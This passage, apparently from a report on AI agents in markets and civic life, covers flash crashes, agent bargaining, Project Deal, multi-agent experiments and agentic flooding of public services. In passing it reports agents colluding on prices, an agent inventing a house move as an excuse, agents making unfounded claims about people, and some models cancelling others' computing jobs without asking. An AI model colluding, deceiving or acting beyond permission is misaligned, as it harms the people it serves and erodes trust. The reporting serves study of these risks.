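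CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one seller, whose orders made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while they were running. Those figures are weak evidence because much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A better objection is that the seller's program sold more than half of its contracts after prices had started to recover, so its selling cannot explain the fall unless the market was already short of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As on other days, the traders' programs rushed to take the last contracts at each price before slower traders could, which pushed prices down further in a falling market.

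They also credit the pause with helping to end the fall. This is plausible, because nobody gains by being first while trading is stopped, and buyers have a moment to return. But this happened only once, and we cannot know whether low prices would have attracted the buyers anyway.

### Price swings too fast for people

People have time to watch a crash that lasts 13 minutes. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; published in 2013 under a different title), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for much shorter ones in millisecond price data for many US stocks from 2006 to 2011. They counted an event when a stock's price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day.

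Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of crashes and upward spikes lasting over a second followed a power law, a regular statistical pattern. The pattern broke down when they included events shorter than about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes, which is about the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. They interpreted the break as the boundary between a market of people and machines and one of machines only.

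Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price moves and picks whichever of 2^(*m*+1) strategies has done best recently. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so among 1,600 traders an average of 100 would share each strategy and buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, whereas with little crowding they grow roughly with its square root.

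Other researchers dispute the cause. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to intermarket sweep orders. A trader who sends one can take every order in one exchange's book, down to very poor prices, even if other exchanges have better offers further down their books. This is legal because US rules protect only the best price at each exchange. Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause, since spikes were about as common as crashes. This counts against a rule that affects only selling, but sweep orders can push prices either way.

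*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) identifies 5,529 such events among large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order that a person could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose book was densely filled, had nine. The data recorded times only to the second, so the sequence of trades within each second is partly guesswork.

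Later data with finer timing also point to gaps in the order book. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a somewhat different set of 100 in 2021. A third of the 2021 total fell on a single day, 28 January, during a wave of forced buying by investors who had bet on falling prices. The events tended to occur when few orders were waiting. Henrichs and colleagues argue that cancelled orders could open such gaps whether people or programs cancelled them.

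These objections seriously weaken the claim that a separate machine ecology causes the swings, but do much less to weaken the claim that matters for human control, which is that the swings happen too fast for people to stop. If a person's clumsy order starts a crash that ends 400 milliseconds later, nobody has time to intervene, including that person.

### Circuit breakers, delays and batches

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too fast. After the flash crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges to extend this protection to individual stocks. The first version stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This rule would have stopped many of the absurd trades of 6 May, but it is too coarse for most ultrafast events, which averaged about 2.5% and lasted 0.4 seconds in Golub and colleagues' sample.

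Deliberate delays address the race between traders. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds (0.00035 seconds). Meanwhile, the exchange can update certain waiting orders to the latest market price, so that fast traders cannot trade against them at outdated prices. The delay is the same for everyone, so it does not change whose order arrives first.

In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at a single price. Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when public news raises their value to $10.05, and the dealer tries to cancel the offer while two fast traders try to buy. On a continuous exchange, a trader whose order arrives a microsecond before the cancellation makes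 $50 at the dealer's expense. Dealers who expect such losses charge everyone else more to trade, and each firm must pay for speed or lose to firms that do. Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as the delegation game between two firms.

Under batching, the dealer's cancellation works if it arrives before the interval ends. If the dealer misses the deadline, both traders' orders are in the same auction, and the one who bids more gets the shares. Competition pushes the price toward $10.05, and the $50 mostly disappears. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster benefits only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one chance in 10,000 for an interval of a tenth of a second.

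*Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order matching, gives a formula for a simpler case in which two traders in the same batch have equal chances. If each batch lasts *L* and one trader is slower by *d*, the slower trader wins with probability (*L* − *d*)/(2*L*). A trader who is one millisecond behind never wins on a continuous exchange, but wins 25% of the time with two-millisecond batches and 49.5% of the time with 100-millisecond batches.

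One drawback of batching is that no new price can form between auctions, so a seller with urgent news has to wait. Aldridge cites a study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020. Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, but fast traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. European regulators found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in the region's periodic auctions copied prices from other venues. Batching may also do little to prevent crashes. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions*, a theoretical paper from 2015, concludes that batching would not make markets much more stable unless auctions were about an hour apart.

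When *Minimalist Market Design* appeared in 2024, major exchanges had not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, though some European venues run such auctions alongside continuous trading. One likely reason is that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data.

### AI agents in the market

Programs already carried out 92% of US share trading by volume in 2019, according to figures that Henrichs and colleagues cite. Most of these programs follow strategies that people chose and tested. The new development in 2025 and 2026 is software that can work out its own strategy. Aldridge calls AI agents the third wave of market automation, after electronic order books and high-frequency trading.

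Regulators mainly worry that such agents will act alike. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that they could amplify price swings by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). This resembles the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model, and it would be more likely if many firms built their agents on the same few AI models. The Bank is considering emergency off switches (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). In November another Bank official, Jonathan Hall, warned that the agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

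These are warnings about what could happen, so they should count for less than the record of 2010. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that supervisory agencies also use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. Machines may therefore take over some of the supervision as well as the trading, which makes it more important that people can still check the results.

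### What people kept, and why politics may differ

People now make almost none of the individual trades, but they still write the rules, decide when trading must stop, and set goals such as protecting a fund against a fall. In a market this fast, they control halts mostly by deciding in advance what will trigger them. When software paused the market at 2:45:28 on 6 May, it was applying conditions that people had chosen beforehand.

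People also continued to debate at their own pace. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists preliminary findings 12 days after the crash, a full report in September, an advisory committee's recommendations the following February, and public comments on them. Official discussion of 36 minutes of trading thus lasted nine months. This counts against the premise that people do not shift to arguing about the rules once machines take over. However, most of the discussion took place among specialists, and it did little to stop the race for speed.

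People with the formal power to change the rules also need to understand what the machines did, or they may not know which change would help. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure one cost of high-frequency trading because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that when US Treasury bond prices swung wildly on 15 October 2014, official investigators had detailed trading records but found no single clear cause.

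Politics differs from trading most in how people judge success. A trading firm knows by evening whether its program made money, and nearly everyone in the firm agrees that it should. Many trading mistakes are also reversible, since an exchange can cancel a trade or a firm can compensate a customer. Suppose a council builds a bypass through an old wood. Ten years later, an engineer can count the minutes drivers have saved, but residents who loved the wood may still think the road was a mistake, and the council can't restore what it cut down.

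The same difference appears within finance. A program can find the best price for a share, but prices can't be used to decide whether Taiwan's gains in market quality justified the losses of its small investors. Exchanges automated the part of trading that had an agreed measure of success and left people to argue about the rest. But a government could choose a measure that citizens had never agreed on, such as permits issued per day, and automate whatever improves it. Trading would then be a closer precedent for politics.

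## How AI agents would bargain and settle matters for people

Everyone who trades shares wants to make money, so a program can act for a trader without knowing much about the person. But neighbours who disagree about noise, traffic or a new building want different things, and at present they argue, complain to the council or put up with the problem. If AI agents could strike deals that both sides accepted, people would have fewer reasons to argue in public. This hope comes from an old idea in economics about why neighbours rarely strike such deals themselves.

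### What makes bargaining expensive

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market has costs. A buyer has to learn prices, negotiate terms, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. These transaction costs help explain why firms exist. A company that needs an accountant every day can employ one instead of negotiating a new contract each morning.

In 1960 Coase applied the idea to externalities, the costs that one party's activity imposes on others. Suppose a workshop earns £100 a week from a noisy machine that costs the neighbour £60 in lost sleep. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the workshop can offer £80 for permission to run the machine, and both gain. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the neighbour would pay at most £60 to stop it, less than the £100 the workshop would lose. The machine runs either way, and the legal right affects only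 who ends up richer. If the noise cost the neighbour £150, the machine would stop either way.

This result, which economists later named the Coase theorem, holds only if bargaining costs almost nothing, and Coase did not think this was true in the real world. Two neighbours might settle the matter in an evening, but with 400 neighbours the talks would cost more than the machine earns, so the council makes a rule instead.

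*The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents may come to learn prices, negotiate and monitor very cheaply. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and start them early, for example opening talks in January 2026 about a rental for summer 2027. The economists do not promise that people will be better off overall. Messages that are easy to send can swamp the people who receive them, and firms may make their prices more confusing to keep ahead of the agents.

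### From a wish to a report

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two travellers, here called Ana and Ben, whose agents try to book the same room for the same dates. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that the first can spend on its own traveller's other requests. Something can go wrong at every stage between Ana's wish for a holiday and her agent's account of what it did.

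Ana's agent first has to learn what she wants. She may be unable to say everything she cares about, and the agent may misunderstand what she does say. Shahidi and colleagues expect both problems to grow with the number of things that matter. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of features, so selling is easier to delegate. The agent also has to know when to stop and ask, because asking about everything would save no time.

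Next, Ana's agent has to find someone to deal with. It can read every listing, but how well it serves her interests depends on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent that belongs to a booking site to the shoes at a bowling alley, which are convenient but stay at the alley. The site's agent may steer Ana toward rooms that earn the site more. An agent she brings herself should serve her better, but the site may block it. Her agent also needs to know who is on the other side, because one person can pose as a thousand people who want the room.

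During bargaining, a hostile message may trick Ana's agent into revealing the most she would pay. The sellers' agents may also cooperate against her. Anthropic's researchers put between three and eight seller agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows them to watch each other's prices.

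Once the agents agree, somebody has to be bound by the agreement. If Ana's agent accepts terms she would have refused, it is still unsettled whether she or the company that built the agent should pay. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes technical means of making agents comply with their agreements. For example, with the right cryptography, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted Ana's financial history after deciding on her loan. That would guarantee that the lender complied with the agreement, but it would not help Ana if her agent had accepted terms she didn't want.

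The deal is easiest to carry out when everything in it is digital. A third party can hold Ana's payment until the booking goes through, and software can check both. Whether the room is clean is harder to check with software, and ARIA treats verifying physical facts, such as whether a sensor reading is authentic, as an open research problem. ARIA has committed nearly £50 million to the programme, including a site in Britain where agents will run small organisations and trade with each other. The site should open in early 2027, according to ARIA's latest schedule.

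Finally, the agent has to tell Ana what it did, in a form short enough to read and complete enough to check. These requirements conflict. "Booked, £20 saved" is easy to read, but Ana cannot tell from it that a better agent would have saved her £60, so she would not know to object.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of nearly all these steps with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they would accept, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's messaging system. Once trading began, nobody approved deals or advised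 the agents. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker one. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not know which until they had answered a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. People then met and handed over the goods. They rated individual deals close to 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

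In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical purchase. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

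People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and of Opus's at 4.05. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and when they ranked their two results, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also fail to detect a moderate preference for Opus. An ordinary customer who sees one price from one agent has even less information than these participants, who could compare their results side by side.

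Some of the agents' mistakes were harmless because the stakes were low. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a house move to excuse its slow reply. The volunteers were colleagues at an AI company spending money they had been given, and nobody had much reason to cheat. We can therefore learn little from this market about how agents would cope with a professional seller trying to exploit them.

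Tomašev and colleagues expect inequality between agents to matter more as the agents trade more often. They foresee agents haggling constantly over small matters, which they call "high-frequency negotiation" by analogy with high-frequency trading. A $2.50 loss on a lamp is trivial, but a thousand such losses a year add up to $2,500. They also warn that a crash among agents could spread to everyone else, as the flash crash of 2010 might have done. They propose a "sandbox economy", a set of markets for agents with limited connections to the human economy and perhaps its own currency. As with trading halts, people would have to set the limits in advance. A completely sealed sandbox would be safe but useless to people like Ana, whose agent has to pay a real hotel.

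### Pricing a street

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could handle matters that affect everyone on a street, such as traffic, as well as deals between two people, such as the sale of a used bike. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In the essay, each person has a loyal agent that knows, for instance, that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A delivery truck's agent is quoted a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the price falls to zero.

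In an invented example, a van can cut through a street of 40 households or take a detour that costs its owner £3. For 37 of the households, the noise and fumes are a minor nuisance, and each would accept 2p. The other three, one with an asthmatic child, one with a newborn and one with a nurse who works nights, want 60p each. The total is £2.54, so the owner pays it and saves 46p. At eight in the morning, when children are walking to school, every household doubles its price. The total rises to £5.08, and the van takes the detour. A permanent ban would lose the 46p saving at quiet times, while free access would let the van do £5.08 of harm in the morning to save its owner £3.

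It would not be worth people's time to negotiate this themselves. If each household spent two minutes on the offer and valued its time at £15 an hour, the talks would cost £20 in total and save 46p. Agents would make the deal worthwhile if they cost less than 1.15p per household, which is plausible for a short exchange between small models. ARIA borrows Krier's example to make this point, noting that nobody drafts a contract over 2p of pollution.

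A harder problem is that households have a reason to exaggerate. If each household receives what it asks for, the one with the newborn can ask for 90p instead of 60p, and the total of £2.84 is still low enough for the van. If all three of the worst-affected households do this, the total reaches £3.44 and a deal that would have benefited everyone fails. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each household privately enters its minimum, the software makes the van a single offer, and everyone receives the same price, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

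That does not work on this street, because a price acceptable to every household would have to be 60p each, or £24 in total, and the van would take the detour instead. The club could split £3 equally, at 7.5p each, but then three households would get far less than the harm they suffer. That would be a majority decision with some compensation, and the family with the asthmatic child would have good reason to object.

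Faster agents cannot fully solve this problem, because the obstacle is private information. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied one buyer and one seller who each keep their valuation secret. They proved that if neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Agents that reported their owners' true valuations would avoid the difficulty, but an agent that did so while others exaggerated would represent its owner poorly. Krier would also charge habitual overbidders a fee based on the price they claim. This would discourage a household from demanding £10 out of spite, but it might also penalise a family whose high price was honest.

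Krier applies the same approach to a proposed ugly building. The developer has to offer every homeowner enough to agree, and builds only if the project is worth that much. Blocking the building would also harm people who might have lived there, and they rarely organise today. Their agents could add up the loss, and the homeowners would have to pay that amount if they refused.

### From statute to thermostat

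Krier describes the result as governance moving "from statute to thermostat". Noise limits, kerb space and peak electricity prices would adjust as people's preferences changed, without waiting years for a council vote. The comparison is apt, but it also points to a limit of the proposal, since somebody has to choose the temperature a thermostat maintains.

Krier acknowledges that somebody has to choose who starts with which rights. On the invented street, the residents had a right to clean air. If the van had a right to use the road instead, the residents would have to pay at least £3 to keep it out at quiet times. That is more than the £2.54 they would gain, so the van would drive through without paying. With 30 such vans a day, the right is worth nearly £700 a year to the average household. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

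Wealth also affects the prices. In Krier's example, a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash. If residents of a poorer street nearby asked half as much for the same harm, every van would go there. Krier therefore proposes using prices for commercial matters, such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values, such as a neighbourhood's character. But a delivery route past an asthmatic child's window arguably involves both, and choosing between a price and a vote is a political decision.

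The state would still have to enforce the deals, since a court may have to make a van owner pay. Nobody can enforce a contract against the state in the same way. Krier concedes that rulers could break their promises, although public records of each deal would make this more embarrassing. Some risks also have no acceptable price. A person planning to release a deadly pathogen would not bargain with the victims' agents, so the state has to forbid such acts outright.

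Krier wants agents in politics as well. Each citizen's agent would learn its owner's values, discuss policy with millions of other agents and look for compromises continuously instead of once every few years. It could also pass its owner's vote on a given topic to a trusted expert. Krier acknowledges that such a system could let small groups block everything, and does not want agents to micromanage nuclear safety or monetary policy.

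It is unclear whether agents settling matters for people would count as deliberation. If the agents only report fixed preferences, the process is a very detailed opinion poll. If they can be persuaded, a citizen may end up on record as holding an opinion without having heard the arguments for it. It is also unclear whether she would have to accept the outcome as legitimate.

### Agents that share a resource

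In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people's agents compete for a shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and ran them with up to five models. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers shared a queue for adding changes to a program before a deadline, urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends shared a food order or booking. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served everybody with a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other.

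The single agent did better in every setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue of program changes | Value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

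In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a request, such as to eat early because of medication. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly every team, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made unfounded claims about people.

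In the computing scenarios, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Fighting was not the main reason teams failed, but models from OpenAI and Alibaba often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work, though the people whose jobs were cancelled would probably have objected.

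These results are awkward for Krier's argument against central planners, because the single agent, which acted as a small central planner, outperformed the teams. But that agent received every user's request automatically, whereas a city government does not know how much each household minds a van. The teams in *Worse Together* shared resources but, apart from lodging bookings that friends could split unevenly, had no market in which one agent could pay another to give way, as Krier's agents could. Project Deal had prices but no shared resource, so neither study tested anything like the street with the van.

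Some of the failures were easy to fix. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For food orders and bookings, 73% of the failed runs succeeded when a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues ran them again without the rule. In the programmers' queue, teams did better than the single agent once they had a lead and everyone knew the release manager's priorities. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the priorities. They had lacked an agreed ranking, and a release manager could supply one because programmers accept that it is the manager's job to rank changes.

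### Agents that share a goal

Agents on the same side can also make worse decisions together than alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

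Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the agents could not catch nearly all of them within the budget. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and letting at least 14 die. The agents had to weigh money against lives, and the teams chose to save fewer lives than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. Two weaker models showed gaps of only one and five points. On another task, a program for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so greater capability does not reliably make the problem better or worse.

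Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer agent had one part of the program to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that patients would die, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis controlled for those three behaviours. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

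Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and have another write down what safety required. This worked on most models and on a separate set of consulting tasks, although the study covered only Claude models and used Claude to label the agents' behaviour.

The teams' failure was more serious than "less safe" suggests, because no agent decided how the system as a whole should balance money against lives. A health service might defensibly choose to spend less and save fewer lives, but in the teams that balance emerged from several narrow tasks that each looked reasonable. If a city let such a team run its budget, the team might close a clinic, and residents might be unable to find any person or machine that had decided to close it.

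Discussion between agents can also fail to bring out what they know. Anthropic's researchers asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, taken together, favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other models in only 17% to 36%. Human groups make the same mistake, so the result is no reason to prefer human committees, but it undermines the idea that millions of agents in continuous discussion would naturally find the best compromise.

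### Small trades and shared decisions

The evidence is good enough to let agents make small trades without asking each time, as long as people can return what they buy and find out what a better agent would have paid. A mistake in such a trade costs about as much as a snowboard. Project Deal shows that the bargaining works among people who trust each other. Mistakes by Visa's shopping agents show that agents still can't reliably learn what a person wants, though neither limitation looks permanent.

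The evidence is much weaker for shared decisions, and better models may not be enough. Agents can probably learn to read their messages before acting. But several of the most effective remedies depended on someone outside the group setting a rule about which changes mattered most, how soon urgent patients must be seen, or who was responsible for safety. In the experiments, the researchers could simply write these rules down. On a real street, the residents disagree about the rule itself, such as whether a nurse's sleep matters more than cheap deliveries. Once they chose a rule, agents could apply it to every passing van, and the residents might stop arguing about individual vans. They would still have to argue about the rule, perhaps more fiercely than before, because it would be applied automatically.

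## Whether human talk would shrink or multiply

If agents settled most small disputes, people would have less need to argue about each one. *The Last Conversation* predicts silence as a result, but that follows only if the number of matters people deal with stays about the same. Email made messages much easier to send, so people sent far more of them.

### Three counts of talk

Predictions about "talk" can refer to the number of all messages sent by people or machines, the number of messages that a person writes or reads, or the number of public arguments that can change a decision. Public quiet means a fall in the last of these.

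Suppose a town's residents and businesses handle 1,000 matters a month, such as parking appeals and repair bookings, with ten messages each. People write and read all 10,000 messages. AI agents then cut the messages per matter to one, but handling a matter takes so little effort that 20 times as many are worth raising. The total doubles to 20,000 messages. If people see only a tenth of them, the number they see falls from 10,000 to 2,000. A council that decides 30 questions a month and has time to weigh ten arguments on each can still consider at most 300 arguments a month, however many it receives.

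The twentyfold growth is an invented figure, and it may be too high for a whole town. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) report in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that requests for city services rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for making them. But residents still had to notice the problems themselves, and agents could do that for them too. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne expects people to take on tasks that were never worth the effort, such as negotiating a lease. A British resident can already use AI to scan every planning notice within three miles and object to all of them, as Peters points out in *Drowning in AI tide*. A writer in Computer Weekly says that having an agent appeal a council tax band takes one click and costs about 12p.

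### Congestion and the arms race

Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as a surge, caused by AI, in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 likely cases in 11 of them, counting a case only if the affected body or a reputable outside source had attributed the surge to AI. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts blamed AI-written claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In nearly all the cases, AI wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand.

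This method can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and officials probably notice long-winded AI prose more easily than other causes.

A dispute over a go-kart track in Sydney shows how large a surge can be. The track's operators asked for help when they risked losing their lease, and supporters using AI sent the city 3,682 submissions, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The previous record was 800. The operators boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them in 23 hours, so staff would have to spend most of the 45 days on other work, such as logging and answering the submissions.

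When people compete for something scarce, congestion can become an arms race. Suppose 100 researchers each apply for five of 50 grants, and each grant has one winner. Each grant draws ten applications on average, and each researcher can expect to win half a grant. If agents let everyone apply for all 50, each grant draws 100 applications. Researchers still expect half a grant each, but the funders have ten times as much to read. Nobody cuts back, because a researcher who returned to five applications while the others kept sending 50 would expect only a twentieth of a grant. Limiting everyone to five would leave the researchers as well off as before and spare the funders the extra reading.

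Governments have started to respond. In 17% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases they added obstacles such as fees, and in 25% they introduced AI tools of their own. Ireland's data protection regulator asked people to keep their complaints short (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). The British Academy draws lots among applications that score above a cutoff, which mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes as a way to avoid demanding ever more work from both sides.

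A resident could type one sentence and have her AI system expand it to three pages, which the council's AI system could then condense back to one sentence for an official. This produces more text, but the official learns no more than he would have from reading the original sentence.

### Comments and ballots

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's main air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. An agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments, but this plan had drawn more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the emails, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

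The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many emails were fake. The board was under other pressure too, since nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Still, people inside the agency believed the emails had influenced the vote. If they were right, some of the emails that influenced it may not have expressed anyone's opinion.

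AI can also change what real people's comments contain. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, asked several AI models to comment on 558 proposed US federal rules and compared their comments with the public's. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one made by a person. People opposed a proposal outright in 30% of their claims, while the models did so in 5%. Arguments from personal experience made up 6% of human claims and less than 1% of those from GPT-5 mini. Most of the models agreed least often with labour unions.

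The newest model in this comparison was GPT-5, which is now well behind the best models. A resident who tells a current model about her child's asthma would probably get a letter that mentions it. But a resident who types only "object to this" may send a polite procedural suggestion, milder than what she would have said at a meeting.

The evidence on ballot measures is thinner. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, warns that AI makes it cheap to draft a citizens' initiative, collect signatures and persuade voters, but the main example is a hypothetical European referendum in 2029. There is a real case of AI drafting by an official. The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to write laws and policies for about 20,000 people, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*.

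### What the agents said to each other on Moltbook

Within weeks, the homepage of Moltbook, the network for AI agents that Clark visited, listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But when the site claimed 1.5 million agents, security researchers found its database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts ran those agents.

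Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the agents' activity people directed, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and repeated prompting by a person should make those intervals irregular. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of these agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six themes that had spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

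The test is rough, because a technical fault can make an autonomous agent post irregularly and a person can schedule advertisements at regular intervals. Li's other indicators of human involvement, such as promotional wording, showed no association with timing. Li takes this to mean that they capture different kinds of influence, but timing may also be a poor guide to human involvement. A 44-hour shutdown provides better evidence, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it, as we would expect if people were watching them closely.

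*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that even an agent that posts on its own schedule follows a personality and posting rules that its owner wrote. The claim in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) that the site has no human users in the loop is therefore hard to defend.

Moltbook also had little conversation. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment, and four accounts produced 32% of all comments. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded strongly to social rewards but engaged in little dialogue. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that machines will develop a public life of their own, and better evidence that a relatively small number of people with software can produce millions of messages that hardly anyone answers.

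### Summaries and delegates

The case for silence is stronger for the second count, because machines could increasingly mediate what people say to each other. At least seven US federal agencies already use AI to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy, that such tools let governments listen to far more people than they could before, but that officials never see what the summaries leave out.

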